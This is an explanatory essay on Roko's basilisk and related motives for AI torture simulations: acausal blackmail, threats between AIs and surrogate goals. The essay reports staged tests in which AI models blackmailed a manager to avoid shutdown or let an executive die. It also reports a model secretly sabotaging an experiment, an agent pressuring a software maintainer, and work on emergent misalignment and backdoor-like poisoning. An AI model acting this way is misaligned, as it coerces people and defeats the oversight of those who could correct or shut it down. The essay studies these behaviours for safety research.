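Commitment races are a serious worry about AIs that can inspect one another. They matter less to Roko's donors, who could imagine the AI's commitments but had no way to learn them. An AI gains nothing by committing first if people can't see the commitment. It might still commit too early and too broadly, for example by resolving to punish everyone who ever defied it without first working out whether that would do any good. Refusers could then suffer even though the threat had never won the AI any help. Refusing removes the incentive to threaten a person, but it doesn't protect them from an AI that carries out threats regardless.

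### AIs with opposite demands

Anyone who takes the basilisk seriously also has to consider other possible AIs. One might punish people who failed to help build it. Another might punish those who helped its rival, and a third, whose makers valued caution, might punish everyone who hurried. The Slate Star Codex essay, which is partly a joke, starts from premises close to Roko's but ends with a benign version, in which superintelligences across many universes merge into a being that embodies the moral law and wants only for people to be good.

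Critics of Pascal's wager similarly object that many possible gods demand different kinds of worship. The threats don't have to cancel exactly. Suppose refusing to help carries a one in 100 million chance of torture, and helping carries a chance nine-tenths as large, from an AI that wanted something else. The difference is one in a billion, which could still matter if the torture were bad enough. But you would have to know which chance was larger, and nobody has a good way of estimating either.

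The variety of possible AIs also weakens the motive to punish. If 100 possible AIs make demands and a person can satisfy only one of them, each AI can expect about a hundredth of the help. It would still have to use all the resources needed to torture the people who obeyed a different AI.

One reply, in the April 2026 post, is that AIs clever enough for acausal blackmail should also be clever enough to coordinate their demands. They might be, but in Roko's story only one AI ends up in control, so the candidates disagree about what people should be asked to do, and a joint demand would have to compensate the AIs that don't end up in control. People in 2010 would also have to know that the AIs had reached an agreement and what its terms were.

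Pascal's wager relies on an infinite reward, the eternal happiness of believers. In 2007 Yudkowsky described a finite version, which he called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for five dollars and threatens, if you refuse, to use magic powers from outside the Matrix to simulate and kill an unimaginably large number of people. You think he is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a bigger number. If the number grows faster than your doubts, paying has the higher expected value on a simple calculation. Anyone could then take all your money with the same trick. Philosophers haven't agreed on a solution. Some would limit how bad any outcome can count as being, and others would assign lower probabilities to bigger threats.

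The April 2026 post calls the comparison with the mugger unfair, because the AI could arise on this planet within a few decades and requires no magic. A superintelligence is indeed far more likely than a wizard from outside the Matrix, but it is much less clear that it would make this particular threat and carry it out. The post also ends with the mugger's own argument. It concludes that a rational person who has already thought hard about the basilisk would speed up AI progress, because nothing matters more than avoiding a sufficiently painful torture, even one that is very unlikely. By that reasoning, anyone could redirect your efforts by making up a rival AI that threatens worse torture.

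The author also emphasizes that LessWrong's users reject the basilisk without agreeing on why. But the blackmail works only if all its conditions hold, so the critics can disagree about which one fails and still all be right that it doesn't work.

### Norms among distant agents

Critch thinks that people who worry about the basilisk pay too much attention to deals with a single counterpart. An agent that can reason about one distant civilisation can reason about many, and it would do better to ask what nearly all of them would approve of. He suspects that if distant agents can coordinate, the norms they agree on would include respect for boundaries, such as asking for consent before entering someone's home or interfering with someone's mind. An AI that tortured people for declining a deal would break that norm, and other agents might refuse to cooperate with it.

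Critch also writes that he knows of no powerful information hazard in acausal trade that survives clear reasoning. Several people have told him that the subject harmed the mental health of someone they knew, and he blames the habit of dwelling on the worst possible trades. His view deserves some weight because he has proved theorems about whether such trades are feasible. The norms are more speculative. Critch strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey them. The reviewer of his post doubts that boundaries are central to the norms, and adds that a very powerful agent has less reason to be nice because it has less to fear from others.

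The reviewer and the April 2026 post both raise a darker worry that humans may be too simple for the norms to cover. People leave animals out of their agreements because animals can't take part in them, and a superintelligence might treat people the same way. It could then neglect them or do them great harm. But a creature that can't follow the AIs' bargaining can't respond to their threats either, so the AIs would have no reason to blackmail it, just as people who mistreat chickens have no reason to blackmail them.

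## Other reasons to simulate people

An AI might simulate people for reasons other than punishment. Bostrom imagines an AI that creates trillions of conscious minds to see how they react. He calls the general problem mind crime, meaning harm that an AI does to minds inside its own computation. In the other disasters he describes, the AI does its damage in the outside world, according to a summary of his book on the website of the think tank IEET. But mind crime could happen on a sealed computer while the owners thought the AI was only working on a problem.

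Whole populations of such minds could suffer. Sotala and Gloor (2017) argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that risks of severe suffering on an astronomical scale (s-risks) are comparable to the risk of human extinction in severity and probability. They add that a superintelligence could also prevent such suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* distinguishes incidental s-risks, in which suffering is a side effect of pursuing another goal, from agential ones, in which somebody powerful causes it on purpose. Modelling people to predict them creates an incidental risk, while threatening them creates an agential one. For any such motive, it matters whether the simulated minds have to suffer or be particular people, and whether a cruder model or a bluff would work as well.

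### Prediction and research

An AI that deals with people has to predict them, and Yudkowsky warns that the best predictive model of a person might be detailed enough to be a person. For example, to get an official to agree to a request, an AI could test 10,000 wordings, each on a separate model of her, and delete each model after it answered. If some of the wordings were threats, some of the models might be terrified. Yudkowsky notes that even reading the directions on a toaster oven involves working out what their writer meant, so an AI could end up modelling minds during routine tasks.

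This AI is trying to predict what the official will do, and the suffering of its models of her doesn't help it do that. It needs a model of her in particular, but that model can be a person without being her. The official therefore has little reason to fear for herself, although the harm to the models would be just as real.

A cruder model would often be enough. An insurer can predict how many young drivers will crash next year without imagining any of them in detail. Some current algorithms make predictions by running many slightly different versions of a system. But Yudkowsky thinks an AI advanced enough to model human minds in detail might usually have found a more efficient method, such as calculating with a range of possible people at once. He adds that this wouldn't rule out mind crime, because even an efficient model might contain enough of the right computations to be conscious.

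Research could require far more simulations. In *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks* (2023), the philosopher Saad imagines researchers simulating civilisations to study disasters, wars or the course of evolution. They would need many runs to learn how often each outcome occurs. If one simulated civilisation in 1,000 destroyed itself in a nuclear war, 10,000 runs would produce only about ten cases to study. Yudkowsky suggests that an AI might also model alien civilisations to work out whether any exist nearby, or because it suspects that aliens are simulating it.

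Hardly any of this research requires simulating particular real people. A study of how wars start can use invented populations, and even a historian's simulation may need accurate versions of only a few leaders. Suffering is harder to leave out, because fear and pain affect what people do in a war. But a simulation could represent fear with a rule about when soldiers run away, without anyone feeling afraid.

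Saad argues that even a superintelligence would want to run simulations, because its computing power would be limited and it could never predict a society exactly from the laws of physics. That seems right, but limited computing power is also a reason to keep each simulation as simple as the question allows. Saad expects most large simulated societies to contain no conscious minds. If nothing halts technological progress, he estimates a 60 percent chance or so that large simulations with conscious minds become feasible within a century. If they do, he puts the chance that people or AIs run them in large numbers at about 75 percent, which makes the combined probability about 45 percent. These estimates are one philosopher's rough guesses, and they include simulations whose inhabitants are happy.

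An AI that cared about simulated minds could avoid most of this harm. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) compare the problem to acting. A digital actor may play a grieving widow, but not by creating an inner character who really grieves. They think it may often be feasible to design digital minds that achieve important goals without suffering. To enforce such rules, society might have to inspect an AI's private thoughts, perhaps with a digital inspector that reports any crime and forgets everything else.

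The inspector would have to know which computations are people. Yudkowsky has proposed a test, called a nonperson predicate, that would return only "definitely not a person" or "don't know". A test that always returned "don't know" would be safe but useless. A useful test has to approve some programs complex enough to model humans, and an AI searching for the best approved program might find one containing a person the test failed to detect. The makers also cannot safely ask the AI to solve the problem by predicting what people would conclude about consciousness after a thousand years of thought, because the AI might simulate those people to make the prediction.

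### Digital workers

Saad also considers an economy that relies on simulated workers. If anxious concentration made them more productive, an owner who cared only about output would keep them anxious. The owner could also move uncooperative workers into unpleasant simulations to make the others obey. Unlike the punishment in Roko's story, this punishment could still change the behavior of the workers it is meant to influence.

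The owner would have easier options, though. They could save a copy of a willing worker at the start of a good day and run it again whenever another worker refuses. It is also unclear whether misery would make minds more productive when their owners can redesign them. The risk seems greatest with emulations, if people learn to copy brains before they learn to edit them.

### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

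An AI could also use copies to threaten a living person. Adam Elga's philosophy paper *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* describes a case in which this should work even on someone who cares nothing for his copies. Dr. Evil sits in an impregnable base on the moon and plans to destroy the Earth. The Philosophy Defense Force sends him a message saying that it has created a duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the base. Dup's experiences are always indistinguishable from Dr. Evil's, and he is reading the same message. The Force will treat Dup well if he surrenders within ten minutes and torture him if he doesn't. Dr. Evil knows that the Force never lies.

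Elga concludes that Dr. Evil should surrender, because he can't tell whether he is Dr. Evil or Dup and should think each equally likely. Suppose Dr. Evil would lose 10 units by abandoning his plan, and Dup would lose 1,000 by being tortured. His expected loss is then 500 if he refuses and 5 if he surrenders.

Elga defends the equal odds by describing a man called Al. While Al sleeps, researchers toss a coin with a 10 percent chance of landing heads, and they duplicate him whatever the result. In the morning, Al and his duplicate wake in indistinguishable states. Let p be the probability that Al should then assign to being Al. Elga makes three claims about the probability Al should assign to heads.

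1. When he wakes, it is 10 percent, because he has learned nothing about the coin.
2. If he learned that he was Al, it would still be 10 percent, because the researchers make a duplicate either way.
3. If he learned only that "either the coin landed heads and I am Al, or it landed tails and I am the duplicate", it should again be 10 percent.

The first two claims make the coin irrelevant to who he is, so the probability of heads in the third case is

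$$\frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0.9\,(1-p)}.$$

This equals 10 percent only if p is one half. If Al were 90 percent sure of being Al, it would be 50 percent.

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga supports it with a version in which the researchers let only Al wake up after heads and only the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes has exactly the information that the third claim describes. If he trusts his memories of being Al, he concludes that the coin landed heads. But someone was going to wake with those memories however the coin landed, and nine times out of ten it would be the duplicate. So Elga thinks that waking up gives the person no evidence about how the coin landed.

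A critic can answer that this assumes what Elga set out to prove, because anyone who thinks Al's memories are some evidence that he is Al will also think that waking up is some evidence of heads. Weatherson (2005), in *Should we respond to evil with indifference?*, objects more generally that such principles confuse risk with uncertainty. A fair coin involves risk, because you know the odds. Dr. Evil may have no odds for who he is, in which case assigning even odds would be false precision.

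With the payoffs above, surrendering is better for Dr. Evil even if he is probably not Dup, as long as the chance that he is exceeds about 1 percent. To refuse, he would have to be almost certain that he wasn't Dup, which is difficult because he knows that Dup has the same memories.

Dr. Evil could have protected himself by filling his base with hundreds of brains in vats, each in the same mental state as his own and each to be tortured if it surrendered. He would then probably be one of those brains, so he should refuse to surrender. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and he could respond with millions. Elga is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth might depend on such a "brain race".

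The threat is much weaker outside the story. The copies must match the guard's experiences from moment to moment, so a cruder model isn't enough, and an AI in a box has presumably never scanned its guard's brain. The guard also can't be sure the AI is honest. Elga's principle covers only people who exist in the same possible world, and he calls it absurd to think yourself as likely to be a brain in a vat as an ordinary person. If the guard thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI has made any copies of him, then on this principle his chance of being a copy is at most 1 in 1,000, even if the AI claims to have made billions. Some rival principles favour hypotheses with more observers and would give a higher figure. With Dr. Evil's payoffs, the guard should keep the box shut.

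Torturing Dup wouldn't stop the bomb, so the Force, like Roko's AI, would gain nothing by carrying out its threat. A less honest threatener would send the same message without making a duplicate.

### Making a rival unsure where it is

*Superintelligence 12*, a reading group's guide to Bostrom's chapter, lists a related motive for simulating people or other creatures, which is to create doubt about who or where you are ("indexical uncertainty"). An AI might run 99 simulations of a rival deciding whether to attack. If the rival knew about them and accepted Elga's principle, it would think itself 99 percent likely to be a simulation and would behave in whatever way it expected the simulator to reward.

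This method doesn't depend on suffering. The simulator can offer the copies a pleasant life for cooperating, or switch off any that attack. People could also use it on an AI. One commenter on the reading group's page proposes testing an AI in several simulated worlds, one inside another, so that it never knows whether it has reached the real one and can't tell when it would be safe to betray its makers. Another answers that an AI could find out by doing physics experiments, but someone replies that it would need to know what real physics looks like.

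Saad mentions a harsher version, in which somebody simulates agents with malevolent impulses and punishes those that act on them. A powerful malevolent agent might then behave well for fear of being one of the simulations. But the people running the simulations would have to create malevolent minds to punish, and the deterrent fails if its target doesn't know about the simulations or doesn't believe they exist.

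### Threats between AIs

An AI could threaten to simulate suffering people in order to extort another AI that cares about them. Suppose that a guardian AI protects human welfare and that a rival, which cares only about making paperclips, wants some of the guardian's resources. The rival has no interest in suffering, but it could threaten to create a billion minds in agony, because the guardian would give up a lot to prevent that. These minds wouldn't need to be reconstructions of real people.

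*CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, suggests that powerful AIs could make credible commitments, for example by deploying subagents that must follow instructions the other side can audit. The guardian could then tell a real threat from a bluff, which Roko's donors could not do, so a bluff might not work. This makes threats between AIs a more plausible motive for real torture simulations than punishing people for past actions. Commitments also help AIs cooperate, because each can promise to cooperate if the other has made the same promise. But if the rival has committed to torture unless the guardian gives in, and the guardian has committed never to give in, the simulations run even though neither AI wants them.

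One proposed remedy is a surrogate goal, an otherwise meaningless goal that an agent adopts so that others will threaten that goal instead of something that matters. The researcher Tobias Baumann calls it a "honeypot" in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*. For instance, the guardian might train itself to hate platinum spheres of one exact size, and to respond to a threat to build one just as it would to a threat of torture.

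Suppose the rival demands 10 units of resources. The guardian gives in 80 percent of the time, and when it refuses, the rival carries out the threat. The guardian considers the torture as bad as losing 100 units. The rival uses 1 unit to carry out the torture threat or 0.9 to carry out the sphere threat, so it prefers to threaten the sphere.

| The rival's threat | Rival's average gain | Guardian's average loss, by its original values |
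|---|---|---|
| torture | 7.80 | 28 |
| a platinum sphere | 7.82 | 8 |

Both AIs do better with the sphere, and nobody suffers when the bargaining fails. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. This one is also "safe", meaning that neither side has to know how the bargaining would have gone. As long as the rival was going to make a threat anyway, the switch leaves neither AI worse off, whether the guardian always, sometimes or never gives in. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* credits the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and the name "surrogate goals" to Baumann a year later. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer later developed the more general theory of safe Pareto improvements.

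The guardian still loses 8 units on average, so a surrogate goal makes failed threats less harmful but doesn't prevent threats. It could even attract more of them. If making the sphere took only 0.5 units and the guardian gave in 5 percent of the time, the rival would lose by threatening torture but gain slightly by threatening the sphere. The surrogate therefore has to be only slightly more attractive to threaten than the real goal. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, names private information as a main obstacle to getting this right. A rival already running millions of emulations might need fewer resources to torture them than to make the platinum sphere, and the guardian might not know.

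### Blackmail by existing models

AI models have blackmailed fictional people in staged tests. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave 16 models from several companies control of an email account at an invented firm. The Decoder reports that each model could read sensitive company data and send messages without human oversight. In one scenario, the emails revealed that a manager was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown, although nobody had told it to act maliciously.

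Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. According to iAfrica, most of the models chose blackmail, though they may have had alternatives. In a deliberately extreme variant, the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert.

These tests are good evidence that an AI can turn to coercion without being asked. They are weak evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary work, because the tests supplied both the danger and the secret. They are also weak evidence about torture. The models threatened a man who could still change his decision, using a secret they could reveal with almost no effort, and the reported rates count threats made, not threats carried out. Even a model willing to let the executive die had a practical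 reason, since his death would keep him from shutting it down, and torturing a copy of him would not have helped with that.

The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had scored zero on this blackmail test. That doesn't mean these models are trustworthy in every situation. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got close to zero by training on artificial dilemmas designed to tempt it, but it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 and later models in situations unlike its training. Anthropic also trained a model on examples of an AI giving good advice about dilemmas it did not face itself. This worked as well on the test as the artificial dilemmas did, with a twenty-eighth of the data, and the company expects the effect to carry over to a wider range of situations.

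*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) looks for new failures in newer models. In one scenario, an AI company orders its research agent to run an experiment that the agent has objected to on ethical grounds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. Ten other models never did so in 200 runs, although many of them openly blocked or changed the experiment. The researchers caution that they searched for scenarios that would produce such failures, partly by testing them on Gemini, and that Gemini often said it might be in a test.

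They also describe an unstaged case of coercion. An autonomous AI agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, and one of the library's maintainers rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision.

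## Wanting suffering for its own sake

In every case discussed so far, suffering was either a means to something else or a by-product. An AI with suffering as a final goal would run torture simulations for the suffering itself, even if it had no one to threaten and no one was watching.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that high intelligence would not rule out wanting suffering for its own sake. His orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use that skill to pursue a final goal such as counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or hurting people.

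Bostrom argues that an AI intelligent enough to realise that torture is wrong might still not care, since on David Hume's view beliefs alone never move anyone to act. He adds that the thesis could survive even if Hume was mistaken, because the AI might have some other desire strong enough to override its moral beliefs, or might be a superb planner without ever forming moral beliefs. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who never cares about pain on a future Tuesday and would choose agony then over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this man is irrational, but the man could still plan the rest of his week very well.

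The thesis concerns what is possible and gives no reason to expect cruelty. Most goals have nothing to do with suffering. An AI that wanted to calculate as many digits of pi as it could might kill everyone to get their computers, but using any of those computers for torture would leave fewer for calculating pi. Bostrom also warns against assuming that machines share human passions. He quotes Yudkowsky on old science fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed aliens carrying off women in torn dresses. The artists' mistake was to assume that a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Expecting a superintelligence to long for revenge may be a similar mistake.

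If an AI did acquire a cruel goal, though, it would probably keep it. Bostrom points out that an agent has a reason to protect its final goals from change, because its future self won't pursue goals it no longer has. So the likelihood of such an AI depends mostly on how it could acquire the goal in the first place.

### Deserved punishment

Many people believe that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even if their suffering does no good. An AI that adopted this belief would have a reason to torture people for things they could no longer change.

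*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 1,084 people meant to measure how common the extreme form of this belief is. Respondents counted as holding it only if they met three conditions. They had to agree that humanity should build a hell if none exists, so that the wicked suffer terribly without end. They also had to choose "forever" when asked separately how long evil people should feel unbearable pain, and to say that at least 1 percent of humanity deserves this. Between 11 and 14 percent of respondents in the United States, Britain and Pakistan met all three conditions, as did 19 to 25 percent in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey.

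Someone who answered at random would rarely meet all three conditions, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the whole result. But it is easy to endorse hell in an online survey, and some of these people might change their minds if they had to watch the suffering. Judging by these figures, an AI that followed majority opinion would probably not build a hell, but the risk is larger if the AI takes its values from a smaller group.

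An AI that believed in retribution would have a motive to punish people for past acts, which Roko's well-meaning AI lacks. It would also have a reason to rebuild particular people, since tormenting a stranger doesn't punish the guilty. However, it would punish the people it considered guilty, and hardly any moral tradition condemns people for failing to fund AI research. Roko's donors would be in danger only if some future movement came to see building the AI as a sacred duty.

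### Cruel and fanatical rulers

An AI could also serve someone who wants others to suffer. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on people who score very highly on at least some of four traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy and sadism. It recounts that Hitler had the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, Hitler loved the film and watched it repeatedly. Althaus and Baumann fear that advanced technology would let a ruler like this cause suffering on an unprecedented scale, with nobody left to restrain him.

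They acknowledge that historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm, and that political instability or extremist ideas may explain the atrocities better than anyone's personality does. They also say the evidence that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and extremism is fairly weak. But the worry about torture needs less evidence, because it requires only that a sadist might one day control a superintelligence.

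*Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes sadists, who enjoy making others suffer, from fanatics, who may think it morally good to inflict extreme suffering on wrongdoers. For some fanatics, the wrongdoers include everyone outside their ideology, which is most of humanity. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* identifies fanaticism as a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800. It argues that the worst futures may come from an AI that does exactly what a fanatic intends, so progress in making AI obedient would not help. Asking fanatics to reflect on their values would not help either, because they might endorse the same values afterwards.

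The essay also gives reasons for hope. Fanatical ideologies control only a small fraction of the world's economy, their dogmatism makes them bad at finding things out, and talented people leave them when they can, as Jewish scientists left Nazi Germany. But fanatics could steal an AI that someone else built. And if several powers divided up the accessible universe, a fanatical one with 1 percent of it could still cause astronomical suffering.

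An obedient AI would inflict suffering only to obey a master who wants it for its own sake, so the torture might stop if the master repented or died. The master could prevent that by training the AI to have the same final goal. The superintelligence could also begin as an emulation of the master. Bostrom thinks an emulation might keep the original person's motives even after becoming far more intelligent, though the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. The reference entry *risks from malevolent actors* mentions a proposal to emulate only people who score low on malevolence.

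This route to a cruel AI requires the fewest assumptions about AI. Sadists and fanatics exist, some have ruled large countries, and a technology that does what its owner wants would also do what a sadistic or fanatical owner wants.

### Spite from competition

The same reference entry mentions a proposal to reduce malevolent traits in AI training environments. One such trait is spite, a willingness to accept a loss to make someone else worse off. Suppose developers run a contest between AIs and copy only the winner. One AI has 50 points and the leader has 52. If the AI can give up 1 point to destroy 5 of the leader's, it wins 49 to 47. After many contests like this, the surviving AIs might habitually harm rivals. If the developers instead rewarded each AI for its own score, the attack would only lose it a point.

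This route is the most speculative. An AI trained in such contests learns to lower a rival's score, which doesn't require the rival to feel anything. It may also lose interest in anyone who is no longer competing, and a person who didn't donate in 2010 was never its rival. Althaus and Baumann raise the related concern that AIs might inherit from malevolent people a greater willingness to make threats and carry them out. Such an AI might torture people after a threat had failed, even though a calculating agent would see no point in it.

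### A reversed sign

An AI might also have nearly the right values, with one part reversed. Suppose its makers want a future with many minds living long, vivid and happy lives. An AI that learned all of this but valued misery instead of happiness would want many minds living long, vivid and miserable lives. That would be far worse than what the pi-calculating AI would do, even though this AI's makers came much closer to succeeding.

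Something of this kind happened at OpenAI in 2019, on a small and harmless scale. Ziegler and colleagues describe it in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They were training a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, to write cheerful continuations of passages from books. Human labellers compared four continuations at a time and picked the most positive and happy one. A second model learned from these choices to give any continuation a score, and the language model then trained to earn high scores. To stop it from drifting into high-scoring gibberish, the researchers added a penalty for moving too far from the original model's way of writing. With that penalty, the best possible model writes continuation y of passage x with probability

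$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Here ρ is the probability under the original model, r is the score, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β = 1 and the original model assigns equal probability to a cheerful continuation with a score of 2 and a nasty one with a score of −2, the trained model produces the cheerful one about 55 times as often.

While reorganising their code, the researchers introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the score. Reversing the score alone would usually have produced incoherent text, but the bug also reversed the sign of the penalty, so the model learned to write fluent English that scored low. In the formula, r becomes −r and ρ stays the same, so the odds are still 55 to 1, but now in favour of the nasty continuation. Gibberish stays rare because ρ gives it almost no probability.

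The labellers had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when continuing an innocent passage. The researchers were asleep during training and found out only when it had finished. They later suggested giving labellers something like the cord that lets Toyota workers stop the production line.

The accident shows that one coding mistake can make a system that has learned what people want pursue the opposite, but not that such a mistake would go unnoticed in a powerful AI. This model's output was so obviously wrong that anyone watching could have stopped it, and a modern developer would probably notice a complete reversal within minutes. A reversal would be harder to spot if it affected only unusual situations, or if the AI were clever enough to hide it.

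Bad data can also reverse a model's preferences without any bug in the code. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes an experiment on a reward model, the kind of model that gave the scores at OpenAI. Training it on 1,000 pairs of answers from one domain, with the harmful answer marked as better, inverted its preferences in seven other domains. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from. Developers use reward models to train other models, so the inversion could spread.

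An AI with this kind of error would want everyone to suffer. People who had helped to build it would be no safer than anyone else, so it would not be much like the basilisk.

### Hostile characters

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found that teaching a language model one bad habit could make it hostile in general, an effect known as emergent misalignment. They trained finished models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, a little further (fine-tuned them) on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security holes. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that the fine-tuned models would praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about things unrelated to code. Another model graded the answers and rated 20 percent as misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 percent on a wider set of 48. When the training data presented the same code as material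 for a security course, most of the hostility disappeared.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect from training on bad advice. After the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Reinforcement learning, in which a model gets only a score for each answer, had a similar effect, and one model took on a "bad boy" persona in its written reasoning. The researchers also found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they named the toxic persona. Strengthening the pattern made the ordinary model misaligned, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better.

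The leading explanation is that fine-tuning changes which character the model plays. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a language model to an author who learned to write many characters by reading and was then trained to write one, the helpful assistant. Each training example is evidence about what that assistant is like. Someone who slips security holes into a stranger's program is probably malicious, so the model starts to write a malicious assistant, who then gives malicious answers on other subjects too. Writing the same code because a teacher asked for it is evidence only of helpfulness.

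Nadaf tested part of this explanation on a model with 14 billion parameters. Before any harmful training, Nadaf compared the model's activity when told that a speaker was reckless with its activity when told that the same speaker was cautious, and found a small set of internal directions that represent the difference. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, although it also stopped the model from learning the narrow task. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. This supports the idea that the model could already represent a villainous character before the harmful training. But fine-tuning this model on insecure code produced no more misaligned answers than fine-tuning it on the same code with an educational purpose, so the claim about intent has weaker support at this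 size.

The villain probably comes from human writing, but how it gets into the assistant is less clear. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced such patterns in four models to web pages about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably make a model misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers with the same content did.

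None of this shows that the models wanted anyone to suffer. An agent with a final goal would pursue it in many situations, make plans for it and try to keep it. Even on the questions that drew the most misaligned answers, four in five answers in the original experiment were not misaligned. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions. The hostile answers are stock villainy, from bank robbery to world domination, with no single aim behind them. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code by fine-tuning on 200 harmless examples.

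*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) adds some indirect evidence of instability. Costa and Vicente had models play 100 different characters and answer a moral questionnaire on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times per question. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, its ten answers ranged over at least four points for 109 of 3,000 combinations of character and question, compared with 2 after training on secure code and none before either. A model that can't keep a character's opinions steady for ten tries seems unlikely to keep a secret plan for years. However, the paper's measure of consistency fell by 75 percent on average after insecure code and by 60 percent after secure code, so fine-tuning of any kind caused much of the damage.

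There is also evidence that a hostile character can be hard to remove. Nadaf tried three ways of editing it out of a model that had already learned it, and all three failed. Wang and colleagues retrained their model easily, but a more capable AI that wanted to keep its goals might resist. Hostile characters have also reached the public. Anthropic's *persona vectors* mentions that Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, briefly called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments.

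Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character a language model plays is the only part of it that has goals. If it is, a stable cruel goal would require a stable cruel character. If the model also has goals of its own behind the character, its remarks, whether hostile or friendly, are weak evidence of what those goals are.

### How small the target is

A common reply to all these worries is that almost none of the goals an AI could have involve minds, let alone suffering. To want suffering, an AI would need some concept of a mind and of pain, and it would have to value pain positively. If goals were drawn at random, this would practically never happen. Bostrom wrote in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values.

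This reply is less convincing for AIs that learn from human writing. Their training teaches them what suffering is, partly so that they can avoid causing it, and the writing they learn from includes many people who want revenge. Marks and colleagues expect dangerous behaviour in such AIs to come from familiar traits such as megalomania and resentment rather than alien drives. As an invented example, suppose training makes nine in ten AIs care about how people feel, but one in 100,000 of those wants people to feel bad instead of good. The chance of a cruel AI is then about 1 in 110,000. A random draw from all possible goals, by contrast, would almost never produce an AI that cared about feelings at all.

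Stories about AI may also influence how a model behaves. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about not revealing its secret goal, it continued that the goal was making paperclips. Its training probably never rewarded that, but making paperclips is the dangerous AI's goal in a well-known thought experiment. Marks and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Tice and others, in which adding more descriptions of badly behaved AIs to the training text made the resulting assistant behave worse, and adding descriptions of good ones made it behave better. A model could conceivably learn to play the AI in Roko's basilisk, another well-known story, without working through the decision theory.

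Training also favours kindness. People mostly write about torture to condemn it, so a model trained on human text learns from that condemnation, and developers then select for helpful behaviour. If training goes wrong, the result is therefore likely to be milder than a love of suffering. Marks and colleagues worry, for example, that a model might portray its assistant as resenting people who had mistreated it and sabotaging its developer's work in revenge. An AI with that grievance would have more reason to punish the people who built it than those who refused to help.

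## Whether a dead person could be rebuilt, and whether the copy could suffer

An AI that wanted to punish particular people might find that many of them had already died. Suppose a woman called Ruth read Roko's post in 2010, gave nothing and died in 2030, and a superintelligence arrives in 2060. To torture her, it would need enough information to rebuild her mind. The rebuilt mind would have to be conscious, or nobody would suffer, and even a perfect copy might not be conscious. It would also have to be Ruth, or at least so closely connected to her that she had reason to fear for herself in 2010. A poor copy might be conscious but be a different person.

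### What survives of a person

The AI's task would be easiest if someone had preserved Ruth's brain. Long-term memory seems to depend on the brain's structure, which can survive a pause in brain activity. Surgeons sometimes cool a patient until the brain's electrical activity stops, and *Structural brain preservation* notes that this has no major effect on long-term memory or personality. According to *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, worms that had learned a behaviour still showed it after being frozen and thawed, though nobody has independently repeated the experiment and these worms have only about 300 neurons.

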